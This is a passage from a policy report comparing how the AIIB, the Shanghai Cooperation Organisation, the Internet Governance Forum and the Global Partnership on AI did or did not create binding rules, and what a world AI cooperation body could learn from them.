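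People living near projects funded through financial intermediaries may also not know that the AIIB is involved, because the bank gives money to a commercial bank or fund, which then chooses the final projects. Accountability Counsel, which advocates for affected communities, told the review that lack of information about the complaints mechanism was a particular problem in these projects. The bank's management has promised to tell affected people more about the mechanism and to improve project documents and staff training.

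AIIB's revised Project-Affected People's Mechanism Policy took effect on 1 January 2026. One person may now complain alone about gender-based violence, sexual harassment, or sexual exploitation and abuse (AIIB, 2026). A court case no longer automatically rules out an investigation. When a co-financier's office finds a breach, AIIB managers must report to the board on what it means for the bank. Urgewald, a German environmental and human rights group, welcomes a 45-day limit on the time that complainants must spend with management, but objects that the earlier stage, with the borrower, has no limit (*A statement on the newly updated Project-Affected People’s Mechanism Policy*, 2026). According to Recourse, the bank ignored five of its consultant's eight recommendations.

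The new rules would have helped few of the first 14 complainants. Six filed alone, and only one of their complaints might now qualify. It was about harassment at a power plant in Uzbekistan, and could qualify only if the harassment was sexual. The clearer exceptions to the requirement to try other channels first could matter more, depending on how generously the office applies them.

By January 2026 the bank had received 24 complaints and its co-financiers 51, according to Urgewald, and the bank had still accepted none. Its public register, *Cases with PPM*, listed no accepted complaints in May. Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026) reports that by September the bank had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects and aimed to double its annual lending to about $20 billion by 2030. In Devex's *Sizing up AIIB's new grievance rules*, a campaigner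 named Goyal suggests judging the change by whether the office accepts any case within a year.

### Canada's freeze

The other well-known criticism concerns who runs the bank. Bob Pickard, its Canadian communications chief, resigned on 14 June 2023 and said that Chinese Communist Party members dominated it. Canada halted all government-led activity at the bank the same day, according to the Government of Canada's *Remarks for the Deputy Prime Minister regarding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2023). AIIB (2023) called the allegations "baseless", welcomed Canada's review and began its own. The internal review rejected the claims, according to The News International's *AIIB internal review throws out CCP's control allegations*.

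The public has little evidence by which to judge the dispute. The bank's review was internal, and Canada's finance department has refused to release the results of its own, according to Western Standard, a Canadian news outlet. Canada has not left the bank, but in October 2026, more than three years later, its review was still going on and its participation was on hold. Guy Saint-Jacques, a former Canadian ambassador to China, told reporters that the bank was soundly managed and met international standards, and that the real question was whether Canadian companies benefited enough.

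Pickard's claims matter here because the same staff apply the safeguards, though the claims were not about environmental harm. The Articles say that staff owe their duty to the bank alone and that members must not try to influence them, but a member that suspects a breach has few ways to prove it. Disputes about the meaning of the Articles go to the Board of Directors and then to the Board of Governors, not to an outside court. Canada holds about 1 per cent of the shares, so it can do little more than complain or leave.

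### What an AI body could copy

WAICO could borrow the central clause almost unchanged. Its Council could adopt a safety policy and require every training centre, shared model or data project the organisation supports to comply with it. This should not need a new treaty, because the policy would govern the organisation's own work. WAICO could also sign contracts that give the ministries it helps specific duties, such as testing a system before using it in a hospital. The complaints office is worth copying too, with looser rules on which complaints it accepts. Drafters could check how many of the AIIB's 14 rejected complaints would be accepted under any proposed rules.

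The AIIB's leverage is harder to reproduce. It could withhold loans that governments wanted, whereas WAICO has mainly training places and technical help to offer. The AIIB also began with standards that other lenders had tried for years, and some of those lenders checked the joint projects. AI has no equally settled rules that WAICO could adopt by reference, and no group of experienced institutions that could inspect WAICO's projects.

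Timing also helped the bank. Britain, France and Germany joined while its founding text was still being negotiated, when China wanted their membership and they could ask for concessions in return. A European Union member that applied to WAICO now would join on terms others had set, though it could still negotiate over the Council's procedures and first guidelines.

China's veto may also have made it willing to accept a board with real power over policy, since the board could not adopt a major policy against its wishes. In WAICO, China appears to have one vote among 38, which gives it more reason to keep the Council's powers weak. Weighted voting would look less fair to the smaller members, but it might make China more willing to accept binding rules.

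## What has the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation made binding?

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) is a regional body of ten states, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Most of its members' binding agreements concern security, including treaties on terrorism and on attacks against one another's information systems. Their economic plans and statements on AI have no comparable legal force. Five states agreed on the oldest and most exact rules before the organisation existed.

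### Border rules before the charter

Soviet and Chinese troops fought along their border in the late 1960s. In April 1990 the two governments agreed on principles for reducing their forces there. After the Soviet Union broke up, China resumed talks in 1992 with its four ex-Soviet neighbours, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

The five presidents signed a first agreement in Shanghai on 26 April 1996. The text, in the UN General Assembly's *Letter dated 13 May 1996* (1996), treats China as one side and the other four states together as the other. It covers a zone that extends 100 kilometres into each side's territory, with these limits:

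- On the eastern part of the Russian-Chinese border, no exercise may involve more than 40,000 people, and exercises of over 25,000 may take place only once a year.
- On the western part and on the Central Asian borders, the limit is 4,000 people or 50 tanks.
- Within 15 kilometres of the border, no more than one regiment may take part in live firing.
- Within 10 kilometres, neither side may deploy new units other than border troops.

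Each December the two sides exchange figures on their troops and main weapons in the zone. They give ten days' notice of exercises with more than 25,000 people and must invite observers to those with 35,000 or more. These thresholds matter only in the east, since no lawful exercise on the Central Asian borders can be nearly that large. If one side doubts that the other is complying, it can ask for an explanation, and the other must reply within seven days, or two in an emergency. The suspected side may invite the other to visit the area, but does not have to.

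The second agreement, which the same states signed in Moscow on 24 April 1997, limits the size of the forces. Jamestown Foundation's *Presidents Sign Border Agreement* (1997) reports that it took about seven years to negotiate. Each side may keep at most 130,400 ground, air force and air defence personnel in the zone, along with 3,900 tanks, 5,890 armoured vehicles and 290 combat aircraft, according to the version in Заң және Құқық's *The ratification of the agreement between the Republic of Kazakhstan*. Both sides had 24 months to make the reductions. Over nine-tenths of the permitted troops are for the eastern section, which leaves 11,000 personnel and 90 tanks per side for the rest of the border.

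The 1997 agreement also gives each side a right to inspect the other. China Daily (2017) reports that the states held more than 30 meetings and over 140 mutual inspections in two decades, along some 7,600 kilometres of border. That is about seven inspections a year. The agreement was due to run until the end of 2020, with the option of an extension, according to Our China Story (2025). It still applied in 2025, when the states' joint control group met in Kyrgyzstan. Russia's embassy there said that all five states were fully implementing both agreements and that troop numbers were below the limits, according to Central Asian Light's *China and 4 Neigboring Countries Reaffirm Military Trust at Border Security Meeting*. In April 2026 the group marked the first agreement's thirtieth anniversary.

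These reports come from the participants. The 1996 agreement makes the exchanged figures confidential, so outsiders cannot check them. But each side can check the other and has good reason to do so carefully.

### The 2002 Charter

The five states and Uzbekistan founded the SCO in Shanghai in June 2001 and signed its charter a year later. The *Charter of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, in force since September 2003, is much vaguer than the border agreements. Its aims include good-neighbourliness, joint action against "terrorism, separatism and extremism", trade, culture, and human rights in line with members' international obligations and national laws. Its boldest economic aim, "gradually achieving free flow of goods, capitals, services and technologies", has no timetable.

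The Charter created seven organs. The highest, made up of the heads of state, meets once a year, and a secretariat in Beijing runs the daily work. The organs don't vote, and a decision passes if no member objects. A member that disagrees with part of a decision can have its opinion recorded without blocking it. A member can also stay out of a joint project and join later.

Members carry out SCO decisions under their own laws. The SCO's bodies are supposed to monitor compliance "within their competence", but the Charter provides no inspectors or reporting schedule. Members settle disputes over the Charter's meaning by consultation, without a court.

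Under the Charter, the heads of state can suspend a member that violates the Charter or systematically fails to meet its obligations, and can expel it if it continues. Every other member has to agree, so a single ally can block either penalty.

The SCO's entry terms are stricter than WAICO's. A new member must be in the region and must agree to comply with the other treaties and documents that members have adopted within the SCO. Members could therefore put firm duties in separate treaties and still expect newcomers to accept them.

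### What became treaty law

Members signed the SCO's main security treaty, *The Shanghai Convention on Combating Terrorism, Separatism and Extremism*, on 15 June 2001, the day they founded the organisation. It entered into force in March 2003, about six months before the Charter did. The convention defines terrorism partly by reference to ten existing treaties on crimes such as hijacking and hostage-taking. It defines separatism as a violent attempt to break up a state, and extremism as an attempt to use violence to seize or keep power or to change the constitutional system. In each case the act must also be a crime under national law.

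The parties must treat these acts as extraditable and ensure that nobody escapes conviction solely on political, ideological, ethnic or religious grounds. The convention also has a silent-acceptance procedure like the one in shipping. If members propose adding a treaty to the list of ten, the addition takes effect after 180 days unless a third of the parties object.

The duty to help has a large exception. A state can refuse or postpone a request if it believes complying could harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other substantial interests". It can also refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law.

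In a legal note, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE, 2020) objected to the convention's definitions and its lack of references to human rights. The convention lets a state refuse a request that conflicts with its international obligations, which could include human rights treaties, but does not require it to refuse. In 2017, members signed the *Convention of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization on combating Extremism*, which broadened the definition of extremism to include ideology as well as practices, and "other unconstitutional actions" as well as violent ones.

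The 2001 convention also provided for a permanent body, the Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure, which a separate agreement established in June 2002. Now based in Tashkent, it keeps a database on organisations, their leaders and members, and non-governmental groups that support them. It helps with searches for suspects and with exercises when members ask. Under the SCO's *Agreement Between the Member States of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, its governing council, in which every party has a seat, adopts resolutions "of a mandatory nature". The council is the closest thing the SCO has to a rule-making body, although a single objection blocks any resolution. A binding resolution is still useful, because a government that has let one pass cannot lawfully ignore it when its interests change.

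On information security, the SCO moved from a declaration to a treaty. Its leaders issued a statement in June 2006 (SCO, 2006) and an action plan in August 2007 (China Daily, 2010). They concluded a treaty in June 2009. The SCO's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* covers cybercrime and attacks on critical infrastructure, but it also lists as a threat the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems or their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". Parties may not carry out information attacks on one another's systems. They consult about every six months but do not have to share any information.

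| Text | Most exact duty | Who checks | Main way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 border agreement | Caps on exercises and yearly figures on forces | The other side, by questions and observers | Six months' notice |
| 1997 border agreement | At most 130,400 troops a side | The other side, by inspection | Expiry, originally at the end of 2020 |
| 2001 convention | Treat defined acts as extraditable | Nobody | Refusing a request to protect "substantial interests" |
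| 2002 agreement on the anti-terrorist structure | Carry out its council's resolutions | The council, which reports yearly to the leaders | Objecting before a resolution passes |
| 2009 information-security agreement | Do not attack one another's information systems | Nobody, beyond regular consultations | 90 days' notice |

### What stayed declaratory

Economic cooperation has produced many strategies but few binding obligations. In the Bishkek Declaration of 1 September 2026, the leaders promised to carry out an economic strategy to 2030, expand trade, modernise customs and continue work on trading in national currencies. The declaration's economic section contains no tariff cuts and sets no date for the free flow of goods mentioned in the Charter.

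SCO members have been discussing a development bank since China proposed it in 2010. In Bishkek, the leaders noted that the interested members had made "positive progress" towards it and stressed that the work should continue. The AIIB opened a little over two years after Xi proposed it. China could start that bank with any willing governments, whereas in the SCO any member can object.

The same declaration shows that members agree much more easily on threats to their governments. They declared that anyone who offers satellite internet in a member state without that state's permission breaches international telecommunications law. They also approved the rules of two new permanent bodies, a centre on security threats (with branches for information security and organised crime) and an anti-drug centre. A protocol to the Charter formally establishes both and makes English an official language,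 according to BelTA's *SCO leaders sign documents on cooperation at Bishkek summit* (2026). Under the Charter, such a protocol takes effect after four ratifications, which was two-thirds of the six founders but is only two-fifths of today's members.

### Protection or distrust?

Members seem to bind themselves where duties protect their governments and stay vague where duties would constrain them. The 2001 convention helps each government against armed opponents who flee to a neighbouring state. The 2009 agreement treats hostile information as a threat to the state, and limits only what members do to each other. On trade and human rights, where a firm duty would require a government to change what it does at home, the texts defer to national law or set goals without dates.

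The border agreements are the main problem for this explanation. They constrain governments more than anything else on the list because they limit where a state may put its army on its own territory. But each side had reason to fear its neighbour, and the neighbour accepted equal limits. A better version of this explanation is that governments accept precise limits on themselves if the limits make them safer and the other side accepts them too.

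Other accounts emphasise distrust. The bank's delay is commonly attributed to Russia not wanting China to gain more financial influence in Central Asia. Distrust could also explain why the 2001 convention gives broad grounds for refusing requests and the 2009 agreement makes sharing information optional. Both treaties protect governments, so under the first explanation, they should contain stronger duties than they do.

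Distrust alone cannot explain the pattern, however, because former adversaries wrote the most precise rules. The pattern probably depends on whether members can check each other's promises. Inspectors can count tanks, but a security service cannot easily tell whether another has shared everything it knows. The bank raises a different problem because its benefits would be unequal. China would probably provide much of the money, and it would gain influence that no inspection could offset.

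Enlargement has made these difficulties more serious. India and Pakistan joined in 2017, Iran in 2023 and Belarus in 2024. Because the organisation decides by consensus, each new member is another possible objector. If every member had an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, it would pass 53 per cent of the time with six members and only 35 per cent with ten. Real objections are not independent, and India has long-running disputes with both Pakistan and China.

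One result is that the organisation's texts no longer always reflect the position of every member. Eight members reaffirmed their support for China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme in Bishkek, but India was not among them. The members are still consulting on a military confidence-building agreement for the whole organisation. An agreement of that kind worked for five states that had settled on a common border zone, but one for all ten members would also have to deal with the Indian-Pakistani and Indian-Chinese borders.

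The organisation has still adopted some binding measures since it enlarged. The Charter's entry terms bring new members under the older treaties, and all the leaders in Bishkek, including India's prime minister Narendra Modi, signed the protocol on the new centres, according to IANS's *SCO leaders sign Bishkek Declaration at 26th Summit in Kyrgyzstan* (2026). These measures mostly concern crime, drugs and security, as they did when there were six members. This supports the first explanation, because distrust and the larger membership make all agreements harder but do not explain why security measures pass more often than others.

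### Artificial intelligence

Members adopted a roadmap for their AI cooperation programme in Chengdu in June 2025. At the Tianjin summit on 1 September, the leaders issued a statement on AI separate from their main declaration. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* gives the statement and the declaration's AI passages in English. The statement covers shared infrastructure, training, investment and coordinating "governance rules, and technical standards". It lists nine members and leaves out India. Cooperation on applications and support for investment projects are both "on a voluntary basis". In the main declaration, the leaders promised to guard jointly against the risks of AI and noted proposals for an SCO mechanism on AI cooperation.

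In Bishkek a year later they went a little further on safety, declaring that states must ensure the safe and responsible use of AI and must not allow its misuse to deliberately harm people's life and health or to damage states' sovereignty, security and territorial integrity. They also stressed the importance of signing a memorandum of understanding on AI, but the wording leaves unclear whether they had already signed it. BelTA reports that they agreed on a concept for regional data centres, computing capacity and an AI industry. At least seven of the ten members, including Kazakhstan, have also signed the WAICO agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026).

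The five questions give a clear result for these texts:

1. *Is there a duty?* There is no legal one. The leaders "support", "welcome" and "promote" in Tianjin, and the Bishkek wording on misuse is firmer but is still part of a declaration.
2. *Is it precise?* The Bishkek wording on deliberate misuse comes closest. It does not cover accidents, and it does not define damage to sovereignty, which could include a foreign newspaper's AI-written criticism of a government.
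3. *Can an organ add rules?* The heads of state can, by consensus, but the usual method for a firm duty has been a separate treaty that each state ratifies. The new information-security centre might draft one.
4. *Who checks?* The leaders have given nobody the task of checking members' AI systems or policies.
5. *What does a defaulter lose?* It loses nothing under the AI texts. Suspension under the Charter is possible in theory, but the other nine members would have to agree that a breach of a declaration deserved it.

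The 2009 agreement already forbids its parties to attack one another's information systems. It makes no exception for particular tools, so a member state that attacked another with AI agents would breach it just as if it had used human hackers. The agreement does not cover a private developer's failure to control its own agents, unless the state was behind the attack.

If members write a treaty on AI, the earlier cases suggest that it will first address threats to governments, such as fabricated videos of leaders, recruitment by armed groups and attacks on state networks. Rules on testing powerful models would constrain members at home and, as in WAICO, would mainly affect China. The border agreements suggest that China might accept such rules if a rival it feared accepted the same limits and each could check the other. No other SCO member is such a rival in AI. The United States is, but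 it does not belong to the organisation.

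## Why have the Internet Governance Forum and the Global Partnership on AI made no binding rules?

The Internet Governance Forum and the Global Partnership on AI have made no binding rules because the governments that could have blocked them accepted them only as places to talk or do research. The Forum is a yearly UN conference on internet policy that first met in 2006. The Partnership, which 15 founding members launched in 2020, ran expert projects until it merged with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states. Neither rests on a treaty of its own. The Forum's case is better documented because the official who devised the key phrase has described how and why they did so.

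### The quarrel over internet addresses

The Forum came out of a dispute about the domain name system, which turns names such as "un.org" into the numerical addresses that computers use. In 2005 ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, managed the system under a memorandum and a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Kleinwächter, a professor of internet policy who had belonged to the UN expert group that prepared the negotiations, writes in *Contribution to the guiding questions agreed during first meeting of the WGEC* that many governments thought this arrangement violated the equality of states.

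One group of governments wanted a new Intergovernmental Internet Council to oversee the internet, while the other preferred open processes in which companies, engineers and campaign groups took part with governments. Most of those groups also preferred open processes. According to the Internet Democracy Project's *Unlocking enhanced cooperation*, the United States, Australia, Japan and, to some extent, the European Union urged caution about any change.

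In September 2005 the EU moved closer to the critics' position by proposing a "new cooperation model", which the Americans disliked. On 7 November Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, wrote to Jack Straw, the foreign secretary of Britain, which then held the EU presidency. JURIST's *Rice letter instrumental in keeping US control over internet* (2005) suggested that the letter may have prevented a change. But David Hendon, the British official who led the negotiations for the EU, says in *From Oversight to Enhanced Cooperation* that it had no effect on the negotiators and that no British minister or senior official ever mentioned it to him.

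The final talks opened outside Tunis on Sunday 13 November, three days before a UN summit was due to adopt the text. By Monday lunchtime the EU delegates could see no way forward. Hendon decided that the only chance was to use language that no country "owned" and that different people could interpret flexibly. He came up with the term "enhanced cooperation" because he did not remember anyone using it recently in the talks. His colleague Martin Boyle drafted about half a page and showed it to the Americans, while a Uruguayan contact approached Brazil, the informal spokesman for the opposing camp. Both said they might agree. A drafting group then added so much that the chair, Ambassador Masood Khan, compared the text to a Christmas tree on which everyone had hung a favourite decoration. On Tuesday Khan tabled a revised compromise, which governments agreed to late that evening.

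In a 2013 article for CircleID, Kleinwächter traces the phrase instead to EU treaties, where it describes some members cooperating more closely than the rest. Both accounts may be right, since an official who worked with Brussels could have picked up the term there. In both accounts, negotiators chose it because both camps could accept it. This is direct evidence of constructive ambiguity, which historians normally have to infer from drafts.

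### What the Tunis Agenda allows

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) adopted the text as part of the Tunis Agenda, a political declaration that contains both camps' positions. In paragraph 55, the governments recognised that existing arrangements had "worked effectively". In paragraph 60, they recognised that current mechanisms did not adequately address many international issues.

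Paragraphs 69 to 71 deal with enhanced cooperation, which is meant to let governments carry out their roles "on an equal footing" in international public policy on the internet, but not in daily technical matters that do not affect policy. The process should include developing globally applicable principles for managing critical internet resources. The UN Secretary-General was to start it by the end of March 2006, and the organisations involved were to report on their performance every year. The paragraphs do not specify whether the process needed a new institution or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

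Paragraphs 72 and 76 contain requests for the Secretary-General to convene the Forum and to examine within five years whether it should continue. Paragraph 72 also lists the Forum's 12 tasks, most of which are to discuss, advise or help others exchange information. The strongest are to "help to find solutions" to problems arising from the use and misuse of the internet and, "where appropriate, make recommendations" on emerging issues. Under paragraph 73 the Forum could have a lightweight structure. Under paragraph 77 it has no oversight function, replaces no existing organisation and is a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". Under paragraph 79, other bodies continue to handle other internet matters.

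The bargain left "enhanced cooperation" vague enough that fair-minded readers could disagree about whether it has even begun, but it set precise limits on the Forum. The International Monetary Fund could develop loan conditions through practice because its founding articles left the question open, but the Forum could not acquire oversight powers without contradicting its founding text.

The immediate reaction was that the United States had won. DW's *US Retains Control of Internet Traffic System* (2005) called the deal a setback for countries that wanted global control. Down To Earth's *Net WSIS outcome* complained that the new forum "lacks teeth" and reported that David Gross, the chief American negotiator, had pointed out that the deal did not change the US role. Hendon remembers both sides claiming victory, but postponing a dispute usually helps whoever is content with the present arrangement.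 The contract between the US government and ICANN stayed in force, while the governments that wanted a council had only the promise of a process.

### Two working groups on one phrase

By 2012, governments still disagreed about what they had promised. According to *CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (Major, 2014), the UN General Assembly invited the chair of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to form a working group to examine the summit's mandate on enhanced cooperation and recommend how to implement it fully. The group met four times.

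*UN Internet Governance Discussion* (Hill, 2014) describes two opposed positions on enhanced cooperation. Some participants thought that the existing discussions, particularly those at the Forum, already were enhanced cooperation and should continue. They also feared that more government involvement could stifle innovation or free expression. Others argued that governments still had nowhere to exercise their policy role as equals, and proposed a new intergovernmental agency, a framework convention or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where Hill had been a senior official.

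Hill thinks the group needed to analyse why old problems remained unsolved, but it did not. It worked by consensus, and its members did not agree that any did remain unsolved. Hill thinks the obstacles were mostly the interests of governments and telecoms operators. The United States did not want to change its role in managing domain names, and telecoms operators did not want to lose the revenue that made access expensive in poor countries. On spam and security, governments disagreed about the remedy, and some may have worried that better security would make mass surveillance harder. The recommendations the group agreed on mainly encouraged further discussion, and some members held that even these were not final until everything was agreed. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, the group's chair said in May 2014 that the topic's "complexity and political sensitivity" had prevented it from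 agreeing on a full set of recommendations.

Hill's article appeared on 3 March 2014. Eleven days later the US government announced that it would give up its remaining role in managing the address system, on condition that no government-led or intergovernmental body took it over. The government's contract with ICANN ended in the autumn of 2016. ICANN now answers to a community of users, companies and engineers. That community also includes a committee of more than 170 governments, which all have the same rights on it.

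Kleinwächter argues that this fulfilled the aim of equal footing. He also sees the looser agreement that the United States and ICANN made in 2006 as a reaction to the Tunis Agenda, so the vague phrase may have had some influence. But the 2014 announcement came nine months after Edward Snowden began to reveal American surveillance, and his revelations had put the United States under much more pressure than a paragraph in a UN text had. The condition attached to the change also meant that governments wanting an intergovernmental council did not get one.

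If the dispute had mainly concerned American control, a second working group should have found agreement easier once that control ended. The group had 22 member states and 20 members from companies, civil society, universities, the technical community and international organisations. It met five times between September 2016 and January 2018, chaired by Ambassador Benedicto Fonseca Filho of Brazil, according to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018). One of its two opening questions was what the "high level characteristics" of enhanced cooperation were, although governments had agreed to it more than ten years earlier.

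The second group received 37 written answers and at its last meeting tried several formulas for an overall text. Members still disagreed about whether enhanced cooperation needed a new institution, possibly one for governments alone, and whether the General Assembly and its commissions should do more. They submitted no recommendations. The chair cited complexity and political sensitivity, in almost the same words used in 2014. American control had therefore been only part of the dispute, and the group had not settled whether governments should have their own place to make internet policy.

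Before the UN's 20-year review of the summit, William Drake, a scholar of internet governance, argued in CircleID's *Just Say What You Mean* that the ambiguity around enhanced cooperation was "no longer strategic". If governments calling for it did not want a new intergovernmental organisation, he wrote, they should make that clear. In the review's final text, governments reaffirmed the Tunis provisions, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation", and recalled the second working group. Their passage on internet governance did not define enhanced cooperation or set up a third group.

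### Five years, ten years, permanent

The Internet Governance Forum's first mandate ran for five years. The UN General Assembly renewed it for another five in 2010 and for ten in 2015, according to the Forum. On 17 December 2025, the Assembly made it a permanent forum of the United Nations in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

Making the Forum permanent gave it more security but no new authority. The UN Secretariat's Department of Economic and Social Affairs still hosts its staff. The General Assembly called for suitable staffing and resources and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding. Until then, the Forum's secretariat had relied on a trust fund of voluntary contributions from governments, companies and others, and each host country had paid most of the cost of the yearly meeting. UN officials estimated that carrying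 out the whole resolution would cost about $1.4 million, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025). Most of this was for the department and included six posts. The officials warned that the money depended on the UN having enough cash.

Two other requests may matter more in the long run. The Assembly called on UN bodies to take the Forum's results into account in their work, and it asked the Forum to set up a dialogue among governments that other participants could join. The second request resembles what supporters of enhanced cooperation wanted, but it does not allow the governments to adopt rules.

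Governments adopted the resolution without a vote, but with many reservations. The United States objected to any international standard that would legitimise international governance of the internet, and dissociated itself from several provisions. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, regretted that the text did not recognise countries' different responsibilities and capacities. Several delegations complained about how the final negotiations had been run. Despite these disagreements, governments could make the Forum permanent because its continued existence committed none of them to anything. The next review is due in 2035.

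### What twenty years of talk produced

The Forum, where participation is free, has grown since its first meeting in Athens. *When Internet Governance Meets Digital Cooperation* (Degezelle, 2021) describes extensive changes in its scope, reach, format and scale over that period. The 2025 meeting in Norway drew more than 9,000 participants and held over 260 sessions, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026).

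The Forum's work between meetings is probably more useful than the meetings. By February 2026 there were 32 "dynamic coalitions", self-organised groups that work for several years on subjects such as child safety online and access for disabled people. Best practice forums have collected experience on spam, cybersecurity and internet exchange points, the facilities where networks connect to one another. Policy networks have worked on internet fragmentation and AI. There are more than 178 national, regional and youth forums, which the Forum's secretariat recognises but does not run. The General Assembly reported that such forums exist in most of its member states.

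These local forums are the Forum's most convincing achievement, because people have kept organising them without being required to. They also let officials and engineers in smaller countries join debates that would otherwise take place in Geneva or California. The Forum's effect on policy is less certain. It says it has shaped decisions throughout the world, but attendance and the number of coalitions cannot establish this. Many of the same people take part in the work of ICANN, the telecommunication union and national ministries, so an idea discussed at the Forum may have reached a law through one of those bodies instead.

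The criticism that the Forum only talks is accurate but somewhat unfair, since talking was its mandate. Hill made a stronger criticism in 2014. He concluded that years of discussion had produced no agreed solution to any of three problems that negotiators had identified before the Tunis summit (control of addresses, the cost of access, and security). The US government later settled the first by its own decision. On access, the share of the world's people who use the internet rose from just over 15 per cent in 2005 to 74 per cent in 2025, mostly because of cheaper phones and investment in networks, but it is still only 23 per cent in low-income countries.

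Binding rules on the internet have come from other bodies. ICANN binds the companies that sell and manage domain names through contracts, much as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank binds its borrowers. Governments that wanted a worldwide treaty on cybercrime negotiated one in a General Assembly committee, and the Assembly adopted it in December 2024. The Forum had discussed cybersecurity for years, but governments ready to accept duties did not ask it to write them.

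Reformers have tried to bring the Forum closer to decision-making. In 2019 a UN panel on digital cooperation proposed an "IGF Plus", with a policy incubator, a unit to speed up cooperation, an observatory and a help desk. In 2022 the Secretary-General appointed a Leadership Panel to carry the Forum's recommendations to bodies that can act on them. Yet even critics who want the Forum to have more impact do not want it to negotiate. In CircleID's *Shaping the Future of the IGF* (July 2026), Concettina Cassa and Anriette Esterhuysen call for timelier outputs and closer links to policymaking, but want to preserve the Forum's "non-negotiating character", with good reason. Once a text can bind governments, they send negotiators with instructions and become less willing to give companies and campaigners an equal seat. The Codex food commission had a similar experience when its voluntary standards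 acquired legal weight.

The next meeting is in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, and its theme is governing the internet "in the Age of Intelligence", according to APC (2026), a network of civil society groups.

### From an international panel to a partnership

The Global Partnership on AI began as a more ambitious idea. Canada and France issued a joint statement on AI in June 2018, and in December they announced an International Panel on AI, modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists on the climate panel assess research for governments. The panel makes no rules, but governments use its reports when they negotiate under the climate treaty. No comparable treaty on AI existed, so even the original plan had no obvious route from scientific findings to binding duties.

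The United States was the only G7 country to hold out. Its officials argued that too much emphasis on regulation would hamper innovation and that the panel would duplicate work at the OECD, which had adopted its own AI principles in May 2019 with American support. The founders reduced these objections by changing the panel's design. In October 2019 President Emmanuel Macron announced that the body, by then called a partnership, would have expert centres in Paris and Montreal and a secretariat at the OECD, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. G7 ministers agreed in May 2020 to launch it.

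By then the United States also had a political reason to join. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented the Partnership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. He also stressed that American negotiators had made sure it would not set standards or make policy. That limit was therefore a condition of American membership, and the United States joined partly to show alignment with other democracies.

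The Partnership started work in June 2020, nearly two years after the first announcement, according to Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United States and the European Union. They wanted to connect theory with practice by bringing together experts from companies, universities, governments and civil society for research and pilot projects, according to Science|Business' *OECD to host secretariat of Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

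The founding text of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) was a set of terms of reference, which the Council of member governments could revise without national ratification, as it did in Tokyo on 22 November 2022 (GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022)). According to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*, a Steering Committee of five government members and six non-government members drew up the work plans and set up working groups. A non-government majority on that committee suits a research body, but few governments would accept one in a body that wrote rules for them.

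Joining GPAI was slightly harder than joining WAICO is. According to GPAI, an applicant needed a letter signed by a minister or ambassador, or someone of equivalent rank, and had to endorse the values in the OECD's AI principles or a version of them in the terms of reference. The Steering Committee assessed the applicant's commitment to those values before the Council voted, and admission required a two-thirds majority. China would have found this test awkward to pass. But applicants did not have to adopt an AI law, and the values came from a recommendation with no legal force.

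The two expert centres supported four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Canada and Quebec paid for the Montreal centre, and France supported the Paris centre through Inria, its national institute for computer science. Outside experts volunteered. This was a cheap way to begin, but it made the research depend heavily on the continued interest of two countries, and the results went to governments that had not promised to use them.

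### Absorbed by the OECD

The American complaint about duplication proved fair. The OECD opened an AI policy observatory in February 2020, a few months before the Partnership's launch, and built its own network of AI experts. Most of the Partnership's members also belonged to the OECD, so officials from the same ministries were following two programmes on the same subjects. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, ministers turned their attention to powerful general-purpose models, which the Partnership's projects were not designed to deal with. Britain and others set up new summits and safety institutes for that purpose.

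In July 2024, at a meeting in New Delhi, the members agreed to combine the Partnership with the OECD's AI work. The combined programme kept the Partnership's name and had 44 member countries. India and others outside the OECD take part on the same terms as OECD members. By 2026 the separate institution is gone, leaving mainly the name, a wider membership for the OECD's AI work, and a community of experts.

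In principle, the merger moved the Partnership into an organization that can make binding rules. The OECD's 1960 founding convention lets it adopt decisions that bind its members, as well as non-binding recommendations. But governments did not use the binding power for AI in the five years before the merger. They adopted the AI principles as a recommendation in 2019 and kept that form when they updated them in May 2024. An OECD decision also requires the members' mutual agreement, so the United States or any other member could block one.

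### Why one lasted

| | Internet Governance Forum | Global Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founding text | UN summit declaration, 2005 | Terms of reference, 2020 |
| Who can take part | Anyone | Members admitted by the Council, and chosen experts |
| Power over its members' conduct | None, and the founding text rules out oversight | None |
| Main funding | Voluntary trust fund and host governments | Canada, Quebec and France for the expert centres |
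| Closest rival | None with the same open membership | The OECD's own AI work |
| Position in 2026 | Permanent UN forum | Part of the OECD |

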